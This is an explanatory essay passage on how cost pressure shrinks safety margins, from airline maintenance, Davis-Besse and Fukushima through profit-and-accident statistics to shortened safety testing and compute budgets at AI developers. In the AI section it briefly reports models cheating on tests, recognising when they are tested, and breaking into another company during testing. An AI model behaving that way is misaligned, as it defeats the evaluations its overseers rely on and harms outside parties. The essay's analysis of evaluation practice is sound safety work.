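The NTSB's statement of probable cause does not mention money, and the direct saving from less greasing was small. An aircraft flying 3,800 hours a year needs about six fewer greasings a year at 2,550-hour intervals than at 500. If each greasing took as long as Boeing estimated and labour cost $60 an hour, Alaska would have saved about $56,000 a year across its 34 MD-80s. The larger saving presumably came from lengthening the intervals between whole packages of maintenance, which kept aircraft out of the hangar. The wear check was one item in such a package, and probably nobody weighed the saving from delaying it against the safety it provided.

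The Seattle Times' *NTSB blames Alaska, FAA in Flight 261 crash* (2002) reported that the NTSB also found FAA oversight of the airline had been deficient for at least several years. More recent FAA guidance, *N 8900.541*, limits short-term postponements to 10% of the interval, up to a maximum of 500 hours. An airline must justify them on technical grounds and may not use them to suit its flight schedule, or so often that they lengthen the interval for the whole fleet. The last condition matters because 17 successive extensions of 10% would make an interval five times as long.

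### The reactor head at Davis-Besse

Some nuclear inspections are expensive because the owner has to shut down the reactor. In August 2001, after another plant found cracks in tubes that pass through the lid of its reactor vessel, the NRC asked owners of similar reactors to inspect their tubes by 31 December or explain why it was safe to wait. FirstEnergy, the owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, asked to wait until it shut down for refuelling at the end of March. The NRC and FirstEnergy compromised on mid-February, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004).

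The inspection found cracked tubes. In early March, one of the tubes tipped over against its neighbour as workers removed repair equipment from it. The NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014) explains that sound steel would have held the tube in place. Workers found a cavity the size of a pineapple around it. Boric acid in the leaking coolant had eaten through about 17 cm of carbon steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than 1 cm thick to hold back the reactor's pressure.

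The lining was not designed for that, and it had bulged and showed signs of cracking. If it had given way, the reactor would have lost coolant, and the fuel would probably have melted if the backup systems had also failed. *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* attributes the discovery to chance.

The earlier postponements mattered more than the agreed delay, which lasted only 47 days beyond the NRC's target date, because the corrosion had probably been under way for several years. According to the NRC digest, the plant had "frequently deferred" inspections, maintenance and modifications that could have prevented the damage or revealed it sooner. There were plenty of warnings. Boric acid clogged air filters and had built up on the reactor lid by 2000. In 1999 staff had to clean the air coolers nine times, after several years without needing to clean them, Nuclear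 Engineering International reported. FirstEnergy said people had recognised all these problems but had seen "no collective significance" in them.

In 1993 the industry had judged this kind of corrosion unlikely, because it expected someone to notice a leak before it did much damage. The NRC agreed. That judgement was reasonable only if owners inspected their reactor lids properly and understood what they found, so every postponed inspection weakened the case that the risk was low.

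The NRC's inspector general investigated the 47-day delay and concluded that it was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on the company. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel*, NRC chairman Meserve (2003) rejected this conclusion on behalf of the whole commission. He said the agency's experts had agreed unanimously that the plant could safely run until February, and that the cracks later found were within the range they had predicted. Nobody at the NRC knew about the cavity at the time, so he thought it unfair to judge the decision by it. The NRC digest gives limiting workers' exposure to radiation as another reason for FirstEnergy's request.

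Meserve was right that the cavity and the cracks were separate questions. But GAO's consultants found that the NRC had underestimated the risk of waiting, and even its low estimate exceeded the level the agency generally accepted. GAO also found that the NRC had rated FirstEnergy a good performer while the lid was corroding, and had therefore inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions. The NRC (2004) complained that a draft of GAO's report lacked balance and rejected two of the five recommendations.

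Meserve's defence also depended on what the company had told the agency. In 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution. It admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to persuade the NRC that the plant was safe to run past December. A jury convicted two people who had worked on the plant's answers and acquitted a third. The experts' unanimity is weaker evidence if some of the information they relied on was false.

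Davis-Besse stayed shut for about two years. An NRC task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers endorsed all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. In 2010 an inspection required by the NRC found cracks in the tubes again, before they had caused similar damage.

### Tsunami protection at Fukushima Daiichi

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) put off upgrading the tsunami defences at Fukushima Daiichi, on Japan's Pacific coast. In 2002 a government earthquake panel warned that a large tsunami could start anywhere along the ocean trench offshore. TEPCO's engineers applied that warning to the plant in 2008 and calculated a wave of up to 15.7 metres. The company had planned for 5.7 metres, and the ground around the plant's four oldest reactors was 10 metres above sea level. That July Sakae Muto, a senior nuclear executive at TEPCO, decided to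 have the Japan Society of Civil Engineers study the question before the company built anything.

TEPCO reported the estimate to the regulator on 7 March 2011. Four days later, a tsunami of about 14 metres flooded the plant and left only one emergency diesel generator able to supply power. Three reactors melted down. The loss of the generators was a common-cause failure, so adding more in the same basements would have made no difference.

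In 2012, a commission set up by Japan's parliament called the Fukushima accident "a profoundly manmade disaster". It found that TEPCO and its regulators had known the plant needed better protection but repeatedly put it off, and that the regulators had come to serve the industry's interests. TEPCO also had financial reasons to wait. An earthquake in 2007 had shut its largest plant, the company was losing money, and a sea wall would have cost tens of billions of yen.

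The courts have been more lenient towards the executives. Criminal courts acquitted Muto and two colleagues, and in March 2025 Japan's Supreme Court let the acquittals stand for the two still alive. In a shareholder lawsuit, a Tokyo court ordered four former executives in 2022 to pay the company 13.3 trillion yen, but an appeal court overturned this in June 2025, ruling that the 2002 warning had not been reliable enough for them to have foreseen the disaster. The Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the government was not liable, because a wall designed for the predicted tsunami would probably not have stopped the real one, which was larger and came from a different direction.

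These rulings concern what the law could require of particular people, and a lawful decision can still be a poor one. The cost of the disaster has since passed 20 trillion yen. If TEPCO had put the yearly chance of such a wave at 1 in 1,000, the expected loss would have been 20 billion yen a year, and a 50 billion yen wall would have paid for itself in less than three years. At 1 in 10,000, it would have taken 25 years. Muto therefore had good reason to want a better estimate, but the plant kept running unprotected while he waited.

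A wall would probably not have been ready in time anyway, because TEPCO expected construction to take about four years and the tsunami came 31 months after Muto's decision. Watertight doors and power supplies on higher ground would have been quicker and cheaper. At the Tokai plant, further down the coast, the owner had been raising a wall around the seawater pumps after a new local tsunami estimate. The work was unfinished in March 2011 and one pump flooded, but the others kept two of the three generators running.

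### Shorter shutdowns at US reactors

US reactor owners have also shortened their maintenance shutdowns, but these cuts look much more careful. Around 1990, a typical reactor stayed shut for about 100 days to refuel. By the early 2000s, many owners needed 40 days or fewer because they planned the work in more detail and did some of it while the reactor was running.

Maintenance on a running plant temporarily reduces redundancy. If the owner of the two independent pumps with quarterly tests removes one for 72 hours of maintenance once a year, the plant depends during those hours on a pump that has, on average, a 1.1% chance of having failed unnoticed. That raises the year's average risk of having no working pump by more than half. Testing the second pump just before removing the first limits the increase to about 2%. The maintenance saves the same money either way, so most of the difference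 in safety comes from planning.

Doing the work during a shutdown has its own risks. The fuel still needs cooling, and crews open up many systems at once, often with temporary staff and a restart date to meet. A plant that spreads the work over the year can use its own people, who know the equipment. But managers may fit more and more jobs into each period of reduced protection. The NRC's requirement to assess the risk before maintenance is meant to prevent this.

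Since 2009 the NRC has also let owners set many of their own test intervals if they adopt an approved method. They must assess each proposed change, including its effect on the plant's overall risk, and monitor the results afterwards. Alaska's wear check got no such assessment. The method is still only as reliable as the failure rates owners enter, and a component that rarely fails in tests provides little data for estimating its rate.

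### New pressure on US nuclear rules

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations, with final rules due by November 2026. The order gives the commission at most 18 months to decide on new reactors and 12 months to decide whether existing ones may keep running. It requires the commission to reconsider its assumption that even very small doses of radiation carry some risk. It also calls for removing unnecessary burdens from the Reactor Oversight Process, which determines how much the NRC inspects working plants.

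According to the order, the NRC has tried to protect people from remote risks without counting the harm of not building reactors, such as dependence on dirtier sources of power. Supporters of lighter inspection can add that the great majority of inspection findings have very low safety significance. Inspections take up the time of plant staff as well as inspectors, and the formula for the best test interval shows that testing more often is not always safer. An agency could use the hours saved on minor matters for serious ones.

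Critics reply that the order weakens both the regulator and its rules. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a long-standing critic of the industry, argued that nuclear power will fail in the United States if safety is not a priority. In June 2025 Trump dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson, which made it harder for the remaining commissioners to resist pressure from the White House. NPR reported in January 2026 that the Department of Energy had rewritten its safety orders for a separate group of experimental reactors it oversees, removing hundreds of pages of requirements without public notice.

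Davis-Besse is a reason to be cautious about inspecting well-rated plants less, because the NRC did this there while the reactor lid was corroding. But NRC inspectors had also seen the boric acid without understanding what it meant, so more hours from the same inspectors might not have helped. The NRC could learn more about the effect of fewer inspections by first cutting them at some plants and keeping them unchanged at similar ones. With fewer than 100 reactors in the country, accidents would be too rare to compare, so the NRC would have to compare how long faults went unnoticed before they were found in each group.

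## What the statistics say about money and accidents

Case studies of drift start from accidents, so they cannot show how often cost cuts lead to accidents. This is selection bias, and inquiries can make it worse because investigators read old budgets and memos closely only after an accident. Other airlines may have sent pilots memos like Continental's about unwarranted fuel without a senator ever asking about them.

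Even a fair comparison is weak evidence if it covers only a few firms. Suppose 15 of 20 airlines that had accidents had recently cut maintenance, compared with 10 of 20 similar airlines that had none. The odds of a cut are 3 to 1 in the first group and 1 to 1 in the second, so a cut is associated with three times the odds of an accident. But with so few airlines, the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 0.8 to 11, which includes 1, or no effect. Most researchers have therefore followed whole industries for years, counting accidents at firms with and without money troubles.

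### Airline profits and accidents

Airlines suit this kind of study because US carriers must report their finances and federal investigators record their accidents. Devra Golbe (1986) compared 11 large US airlines in 1963–66 and again in 1967–70. *Fear of Flying?*, Rose's (1991) review of the field, reports that the more profitable airlines had higher accident rates, but that the difference was not statistically significant. Rose thought that studies this small had little chance of detecting an effect.

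A rough calculation supports her. Suppose a researcher splits an industry into two halves that fly equally often, and records 100 accidents in total. The researcher would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level only if one half's accident rate were about 80% higher than the other's. Detecting an 8% difference would take more than 5,000 accidents.

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, used data on 35 US airlines from 1957 to 1986, with nearly 1,000 accidents. Her measure of financial health was the operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs. She took it from the previous year, because an accident can itself reduce profits. Her model was

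Expected accidents = flights × exp(a + b × margin + other factors)

The other factors included the average length of flights, the airline's experience and the share of its flights that were international. Rose estimated b at −0.969. A margin one standard deviation (7.6 percentage points) higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. At the accident rate of the early 1980s, that is a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million flights, or one fewer in every four million flights. The 95% range for b runs from about −2.0 to +0.1, so this estimate alone does not quite rule out zero.

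The link between profits and safety was stronger when Rose compared each airline with its own average over the years. Good managers might make an airline both profitable and safe, even if money had no effect on safety. But if lasting differences between managers explained the whole link, it should have disappeared in this comparison. A change of managers could still have improved both profits and safety.

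Rose also divided the airlines by size. The table shows her estimates of the changes associated with a margin five percentage points higher, based on comparing each airline with itself over time. Incidents are hazardous events that do not become accidents, and her figures for them cover only 26 airlines in 1981–86.

| Flights a year | Change in accidents | Change in reported incidents |
|---|---|---|
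| Under 75,000 | −13% | −19% |
| 75,000 to 225,000 | −9% | −13% |
| Over 225,000 | −3% | +4% |

For the largest airlines, the true effect on accidents could be zero. In Rose's main model, the differences in accidents between the size groups could also have been due to chance. The incident figures show a clear difference by size, but they are less reliable because they depend partly on what airlines choose to report. International flights had only 1–5% of the incidents Rose's model would predict for similar domestic flights, and she suspected that many went unreported. The increase in incidents at large airlines in good years may therefore reflect better reporting. At small airlines, under-reporting in bad years would hide part of the link, so the true effect could be larger than the table shows.

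Rose suggested several reasons why large airlines' safety might depend less on their profits. They can borrow more easily in a bad year, the FAA may watch them more closely, and the public has more information about their safety.

Later studies with more airlines have mostly agreed with Rose. *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety* (Raghavan and Rhoades, 2005) again found that less profitable US airlines had more accidents. *Financial performance and safety in the aviation industry* (Fardnia, Kaspereit and colleagues, 2020) found the same for 110 airlines in 26 countries from 1990 to 2009, and that airlines that spent more on maintenance had fewer accidents. *Reducing airline accident risk and saving lives* (Khadivar, Murphy and Walker, 2024) extended the comparison to 372 airlines in 70 countries. These last two results are not fully independent, because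 the periods overlap and Thomas Walker worked on both studies. International comparisons also have to separate the effects of an airline's finances from those of its country, because the 2020 study found that airlines were safer in countries with stricter regulation and stronger economies.

*Economic pressures on airlines' safety performance* (Stamolampros, 2022) examines economic conditions such as fuel prices, interest rates and stock market volatility. Most of them were strongly associated with accidents and incidents at US airlines. Because no single airline controls these conditions, differences in management quality cannot explain the association. But expensive fuel also changes how much airlines fly and which aircraft they use, so tighter safety budgets are only one possible explanation.

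### Airlines close to their profit targets

Peter Madsen, a management researcher at Brigham Young University, argued in 2013 that earlier studies had been wrong to look for a straight-line relationship between profit and accidents. He studied 915 accidents at 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and compared each airline's profit with its target. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, the risk of an accident was highest when profit was very close to the target, and 7% lower for every 10% that profit was above or below it. Madsen found the same pattern in 5,829 incidents.

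When an airline is just above or just below its target, postponing a repair might decide whether it meets the target, because even a small expense or saving can change the result. An airline far above its target can afford the repair, and one far below would miss the target anyway. Madsen thought that people take risks to reach a goal without realising it, not that managers deliberately gave up safety to hit a number.

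INSEAD Knowledge's *How airlines manage conflicts between profits and safety* suggests that managers at a firm in serious trouble may also become more cautious because they are trying to keep it in business. But the same article says there is good evidence that safety declines when margins are low, which fits Rose's results better than Madsen's.

Madsen's pattern could explain why earlier studies disagreed. When most airlines in a sample are below their targets, higher profits bring them closer to the point of greatest risk, so a straight line fitted to the data will show accidents rising with profit. The line will show accidents falling if most airlines are above their targets. However, researchers in this tradition usually infer the targets from past results or competitors' results, and managers may have been aiming at something else. The accidents Madsen counted also ranged from fatal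 crashes to an aircraft struck by a baggage cart, so they are only a rough measure of the risk of disaster.

Pérez-Granja, Pérez-Sánchez and Pérez-Rodríguez (2024), in *Assessing economic performance and aviation accidents*, studied quarterly data on 94 US airlines from 1991 to 2018. Using a standard model like Rose's, they found more accidents after more profitable quarters, the opposite of her result. But most quarters had no accidents, a far higher share than that model predicts. They therefore used a two-part model, which estimates the chance that an airline belongs to a group with no accidents that quarter, and the number of accidents for the rest. More profitable airlines were more likely to be in the accident-free group, but among airlines outside it, the more profitable ones had a higher expected number of accidents. With the two parts combined, expected accidents were highest at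 middling profit margins.

That is roughly compatible with Madsen's finding, although having a middling margin is not the same as being close to a target. The result is also fragile. Pérez-Granja and colleagues interpret the second part of their model as describing what happens once an airline has had an accident, but in this kind of model that part also accounts for some of the quarters without one. Only 8% of the quarters with an accident had more than one. Their data also include a quarter in which an airline's profit was 50 times its costs, which suggests an error or an airline that was barely flying. One such value can greatly affect an estimate.

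### Injuries at work

Injuries are much more common than air accidents, so researchers can detect smaller effects. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016), Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw used US government data on injuries at individual workplaces in the 2000s. Firms with more debt had higher injury rates. Rates also rose after an unexpected drop in a firm's cash flow and fell after an unexpected increase. Firms with higher injury rates were worth less, which suggests that some had cut safety spending because they were short of cash, even though the cuts left their owners worse off. The effect of the budget alone is hard to isolate, because a firm that loses orders may also change what its staff do.

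In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (2017), Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel compared US firms' injury rates with their profits relative to analysts' forecasts. Injury rates were roughly 5–15% higher in years when a firm met or just beat its forecast than in years when it missed the forecast or beat it comfortably. Caskey and Ozel found signs of both heavier workloads and cuts in safety-related spending. The effect was larger where unions were weaker and where injury claims affected the firm's insurance premiums less.

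This resembles Madsen's pattern, but firms just below the forecast do not share the higher risk. One explanation is that firms that cut costs to reach their forecast often succeed, so they end up just above it when they might otherwise have fallen just below. Neither study can show what a particular firm would have earned without the cuts.

Injuries do not always rise when a company takes on debt. Cohn, Nicole Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2021) found that injury rates at publicly traded US companies fell substantially and stayed lower after private equity firms bought them. Such purchases usually add debt, but they also free managers from having to meet analysts' forecasts and may bring in better managers.

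Injury rates are also a poor guide to the risk of a catastrophe. Most injuries come from falls, lifting and contact with machinery, whereas a refinery explosion may result from the failure of a valve or alarm that seldom hurts anyone. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. A panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, found that BP had mistaken its improving injury rate for evidence that it was controlling the risk of such accidents. A firm under cost pressure could therefore reduce injuries while its risk of a catastrophe grows, or have more injuries with no change in that risk.

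### Competition in aviation and nuclear power

The US government stopped controlling air fares and routes in 1978. Accidents per million flights were 54% lower in the next ten years than in the ten before, according to Rose's 1991 review, although critics had feared that price competition would force airlines to cut corners. The drop was roughly in line with the earlier trend. Accidents that began with equipment failure fell by 71% between 1970–78 and 1979–85, more than accidents overall. If maintenance had got worse, these accidents should have become more common.

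Rose also describes a study of 42 jet engines at seven airlines. After deregulation, the engines went longer between workshop visits but were no more likely to shut down. The airlines may have been removing visits that did little for safety, although 42 engines are too few to rule out a small increase in risk. A before-and-after comparison also can't show how much further accidents might have fallen without deregulation. Raghavan and Rhoades, with more years of data, concluded that accidents per departure had been rising since 1978. Rose had already noticed that the rate was slightly above its trend from 1987 to 1990.

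The sale of US nuclear reactors allows a better comparison because only about half of the reactors changed hands. From the late 1990s, price-regulated utilities sold reactors to companies that sold power in competitive markets. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), Catherine Hausman measured how safety changed at those reactors and subtracted the change at reactors that were not sold, which removes any improvement the whole industry shared. Her measures included unplanned shutdowns, fires and workers' exposure to radiation. Safety did not deteriorate after the sales, and by some measures it improved.

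A likely reason is that unplanned shutdowns are expensive. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling power at $40 a megawatt-hour loses $960,000 in revenue each day it is idle. A regulated utility could often recover its costs from customers, but the new owners bore much more of that loss themselves. Keeping the pumps and turbines in good condition therefore protected their income and avoided sudden shutdowns, which strain the plant. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram (2012) found that deregulation and the merging of reactor fleets were associated with about 10% better operating performance, mostly because reactors spent less time shut down. New owners who ran several reactors may also have had more experience than the sellers, so competition may not account for all of the improvement.

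Hausman's method depends on the two groups of reactors being on similar paths before the sales. If owners had mainly sold badly run plants, those plants might have improved anyway. State electricity policy strongly influenced which plants were sold, so this kind of selection is less likely. A larger problem is that her measures don't include meltdowns. If each reactor had a 1 in 20,000 chance of a meltdown every year and the sale doubled it, the chance of at least one meltdown among 50 reactors over ten years would rise from about 2.5% to 4.9%, so there would most likely be none in either case. The corrosion at Davis-Besse went on for years without causing the kind of event included in her data.

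### Wildavsky's argument against too much precaution

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that excessive precaution can make people less safe. Money and attention devoted to one danger are unavailable for others, and most predicted dangers never occur. He therefore preferred building a general ability to cope with whatever happens (resilience) to preventing specific dangers in advance (anticipation). He also argued that richer societies are usually safer, because people can afford better food, housing, medicine and equipment. By this reasoning, a costly rule can do harm even if it prevents some accidents.

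Randall Lutter, John Morrall and Kip Viscusi (1999) estimated that every $15 million of regulatory cost leads to about one death by making people poorer. By that estimate, a $150 million rule that prevents four deaths would cause about ten. The figure is uncertain because it relies on the link between income and health, which exists partly because ill people earn less.

Cheaper air tickets after deregulation persuaded some people to fly instead of driving, which is more dangerous. Rose cites an estimate that this prevented about 1,700 road deaths a year. She thought it implausibly large, but calculated that even a fifth of the effect would save more than 300 lives a year. That exceeds the number of US airline passengers killed in any of the previous ten years. A safety rule that made flights much more expensive could put some of those travellers back on the road.

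The main reply to Wildavsky's argument is that money saved on one precaution does not automatically pay for another. An airline may end up safer if it spends its fuel savings on better storm training, but if it pays them out to shareholders, it has given up some protection. When Britain's Ministry of Defence deducted expected savings from its units' budgets in advance, the people responsible for the Nimrod's safety could not spend the money on a more urgent hazard. Anyone who uses the argument to defend a particular cut should be able to say where the money will go.

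Wildavsky's preference for resilience is also a reason to keep many of the margins that managers want to cut. Spare fuel, extra mechanics and empty hospital beds help with many kinds of trouble, including kinds nobody predicted. Learning through trial and error, which he valued, works only if the errors are small enough to survive. His argument is therefore a better reason to cut an expensive defence against a single unlikely danger than to cut a general reserve in an organisation where one failure could kill hundreds of people.

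### When cost pressure does harm

The studies suggest that a shortage of cash is more dangerous than competition itself. Smaller airlines had worse safety records after a poor financial year, and workplaces had more injuries when their owners' cash flow fell. Large airlines, which could borrow and had the regulator's attention, showed little or no effect. Both the airline and workplace studies also found evidence of greater risk when a small saving could decide whether a firm reached its target, although the airline studies disagree about the shape of the relationship.

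Who pays for a failure also matters. Caskey and Ozel's result was weaker where injuries raised a firm's insurance premiums more, and reactor owners had good reason to avoid shutdowns because they lost income during each one. Competition appears to do less harm when the firm itself bears such losses, particularly if it can save money by removing real waste, as the airlines may have done with engine maintenance.

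This protection covers only failures that quickly cost the owner money. A reactor owner loses nearly $1 million a day when a main feedwater pump fails and stops the plant, but may lose nothing for months when a standby pump fails unnoticed. Hausman's results are therefore much better evidence about equipment that reactors use every day than about equipment they need only in an accident.

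## Testing time and test budgets at AI developers

An AI developer earns nothing from a new model before releasing it, so each day of safety testing has an obvious cost. Missing a dangerous ability may cost the developer nothing for months, just as a standby pump can fail without anyone noticing.

Developers run evaluations to check whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks on its own. The safety margin in this testing includes the days between testers getting a nearly finished model and its release, and the compute that each test may use. Testers usually count this compute in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Independent testers provide redundancy because they may find what the developer's own staff missed. A developer can also set its warning level below the level of ability it considers dangerous,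 which gives it time to react.

### Less time for each model

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days (Semafor, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter (Investing.com summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. Some researchers said the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons.

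OpenAI said that it still gave priority to safety, and pointed to automated tools and to tests on "near final" models. Automation can save time, because a program can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. But automated tools repeat tests that someone has already designed, and people need time to discover dangers nobody has thought of. Tests on a near-final model also miss the effects of any later changes.

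GPT-4's testing time may be too high a standard for other models, since a small update to a familiar model needs less testing than a new one. A developer that once tested one model for six months and now tests six models for a month each does as much testing overall, but none of the six gets a test that takes longer than a month.

Some important tests take longer. If a weak model fails a quick biology quiz, the testers can stop there. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, reported that its models now pass most of the biology tests that are quick and easy to run. The company can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low, but these results don't show that the risk is high. It supported an extensive laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such long studies finish.

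By July 2026, outside testers were complaining about time too. Some had only days to study a model before release, down from weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Testers often had to share a single connection to the model with capped use, so they soon reached the limit. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, said that models were also cheating more and learning to recognise tests. Testers then need extra time to work out how a model would behave when it does not think anyone is watching.

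Chan said the deadlines were short and access was limited because companies let testers in voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side". A tester who complains in public about a five-day deadline may not get access to the next model. Testers also have their own reasons to ask for more time and access, and their accounts do not show how often a longer test would have changed a decision. Developers could settle much of this by publishing the dates when each group had access to each model and which version it tested.

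More testing time before release would not reduce every risk. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argued that a capable model with harmful aims could already do damage during training or internal tests. Axios reported that OpenAI's models had just broken into Hugging Face, another AI company, during safety testing. Testing can therefore add risk as well as reduce it, just as a plant takes on some risk when it takes a pump out of service to check it.

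### What a fixed compute budget misses

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, studied how much a model's test results depend on the compute it is allowed to use. Most evaluations stop a model at a fixed limit, but in *More compute, more capability*, AISI researchers raised the token limit in steps and recorded how results changed on tasks in cybersecurity, software engineering, mathematics, academic subjects and healthcare. A model can use the extra tokens to work longer on one attempt and correct its mistakes, or to make several separate attempts.

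Models solved about 8% of AISI's cybersecurity tasks only when they could use at least 10 million tokens, and some of those tasks took up to 50 million. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. Performance on mathematics and academic questions improved by about 22% with a limit of 5 million. Extra compute made little difference on a healthcare test, where every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI found that extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running the code it has written.

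The budget had an even larger effect on estimates of the length of task a model can handle. AISI measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time.

| Cybersecurity tasks | With 2.5 million tokens | With 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One recent leading model | About 40 minutes | About 4 hours |
| Models at the current frontier | About 2 hours | About 14 hours |

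Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did. Among models released over the past year, the trend in task length was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. Using the smaller budget, AISI had earlier estimated that task length was doubling every 4.7 months. If the trend were 60% steeper, task length would double about every 2.9 months, although the two estimates cover different periods. A developer that tests each new model with the same budget as the last could therefore underestimate how much more the new model can do, and its test reports would look the same as before.

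These results have limits. AISI estimated the task lengths from curves fitted to its data, and it had not yet published the full technical papers. Newer models also did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the task set. More attempts also make a model more likely to succeed once by luck. A lucky success still matters in hacking, because a hacker can find out which attempt worked by trying each one.

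To see how much compute harder tasks need, AISI compared human working time with the fewest tokens any model had used to solve each of 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks. Token use rose roughly as human time to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. Individual tasks varied a lot around this trend. AISI's rough examples suggest faster growth, from thousands of tokens for a minute's work to billions for a week's.

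One of AISI's longest tests, a simulated network attack called The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. If four outside teams shared a connection limited to 100 million tokens a day and used 30 million tokens per attempt, each team could make four attempts at this test in five days, or 17 in three weeks.

### How coverage shrinks without a cut

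A fixed testing budget can buy less testing over time. Suppose the longest tasks a model can do double in length every four months, and the cost of an attempt rises in proportion to task length. After a year the tasks are eight times as long, so the same budget pays for one-eighth as many attempts. The table starts with 80 attempts at a ten-hour task. The last column uses the lower end of AISI's range, where cost is proportional to task length raised to the power of 0.7.

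| Months from now | Longest task | Attempts if cost rises in proportion | Attempts if cost rises more slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 hours | 80 | 80 |
| 4 | 20 hours | 40 | 49 |
| 8 | 40 hours | 20 | 30 |
| 12 | 80 hours | 10 | 19 |

If task length doubled every 4.7 months instead, and the cost of each attempt rose in proportion, the same budget would cover about one-sixth as many attempts after a year.

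A reassuring result is less informative when it comes from fewer attempts. If a model fails all 80 independent attempts at a dangerous task, the testers can rule out a success rate above about 4%, with 95% confidence. If it has only ten attempts and fails them all, they can rule out only a rate above 26%.

Longer tasks take more time to test, as well as more tokens. If running time grows in proportion to task length, an attempt that takes a model six hours now will take two days a year from now. Testers can run many attempts at once, but they often need to see one set of results before they design the next. In five days they could complete 20 rounds now, but only two in a year's time.

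Developers can avoid this loss by raising the budget, and falling compute prices would reduce it. If the price of compute halves over the year, the same money buys a quarter as many attempts instead of an eighth. AISI is trying to predict the results of expensive tests from cheaper ones, and to find the smallest budget at which a result is still informative. If that works, testers will not need to run every long task in full, but they will still need some expensive runs to check that the predictions hold for new models.

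Harder tests can also cost more to create. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test. To build it responsibly, he would have to buy details of serious, unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Forty would cost $2–4 million, not counting the cost of running the test. One AI company told him that its model could find new flaws on the open internet instead. That would save the tester money but increase the risk to the people whose systems the model probed.

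### Anthropic's warning buffer

Developers set their own testing rules in safety frameworks, which describe the risks they test for, when they test, and what they do about the results. Anthropic (2023) published the first, which included a numerical margin. The company measured progress in "effective compute", roughly the compute it would have taken to train a model without any improvements in technique. It promised to test for dangerous abilities every time effective compute grew fourfold, and also every three months, to catch improvements from better tools and further training. It aimed to design the tests to give a warning while a model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level.

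Anthropic made the buffer larger than the test interval so that training could continue safely while it carried out the tests. If the warning level is 1 unit of effective compute and the dangerous level is 6, then in the worst case a model is just below 1 at one test and nearly 4 at the next. It has passed the warning level, but its effective compute could still grow by half before it reached the dangerous level.

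That margin would disappear if the tests underestimated the model by more than a factor of 1.5. Suppose a tight token limit makes a model look as if it had half its real effective compute. A model just below 2 would then pass, and it would be at nearly 8 by the next test, well beyond the dangerous level. A developer could follow its testing schedule and still miss the danger because it had spent too little on each test.

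A year after publishing the policy, Anthropic reported several lapses. Its latest tests had finished three days after the three-month deadline. Some had left out basic ways of getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step. In one area of risk, the tests had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. The company judged that the lapses had posed minimal risk.

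Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) then relaxed the rules by extending the three-month interval between tests to six months and dropping the sixfold buffer. It still kept the promise not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic explains that the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritise frequent tests over more thorough ones and better methods.

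The explanation is plausible. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) allowed about a month for a full round of testing and the decision that followed, so a team testing every three months would spend about a third of its time on this work, compared with a sixth if it tested every six months. The fourfold trigger also remained, so a much larger model would still require a new round. Even so, the three-day delay was only about 3% of the old interval, and Anthropic responded by permanently doubling it. An airline that overran a maintenance check by that much could fix the problem with a single short extension.

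Dropping the buffer is harder to judge. Anthropic said the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict the exact buffer it needed, and replaced the figure with informal forecasts of how much a model might improve before the next round of tests. If nobody could measure the sixfold buffer, removing the number may not have made any model more dangerous. But staff could check their testing against a fixed figure, and the company had used it in its own review to find a gap in that testing. With an informal forecast, they have no agreed point at which the remaining margin is too small.

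| Anthropic's policy | When it must test or report | Stated buffer | When it must pause or delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Tests at every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | Sixfold | Whenever its models outgrow its safety measures |
| October 2024 to May 2025 | Full tests after a fourfold rise, or after six months of other improvements | None, only informal forecasts | When it cannot put the required safeguards in place, with some temporary substitutes allowed |
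| February 2026 | A risk report every three to six months, with no compute trigger | None | In two situations that depend on its competitors |

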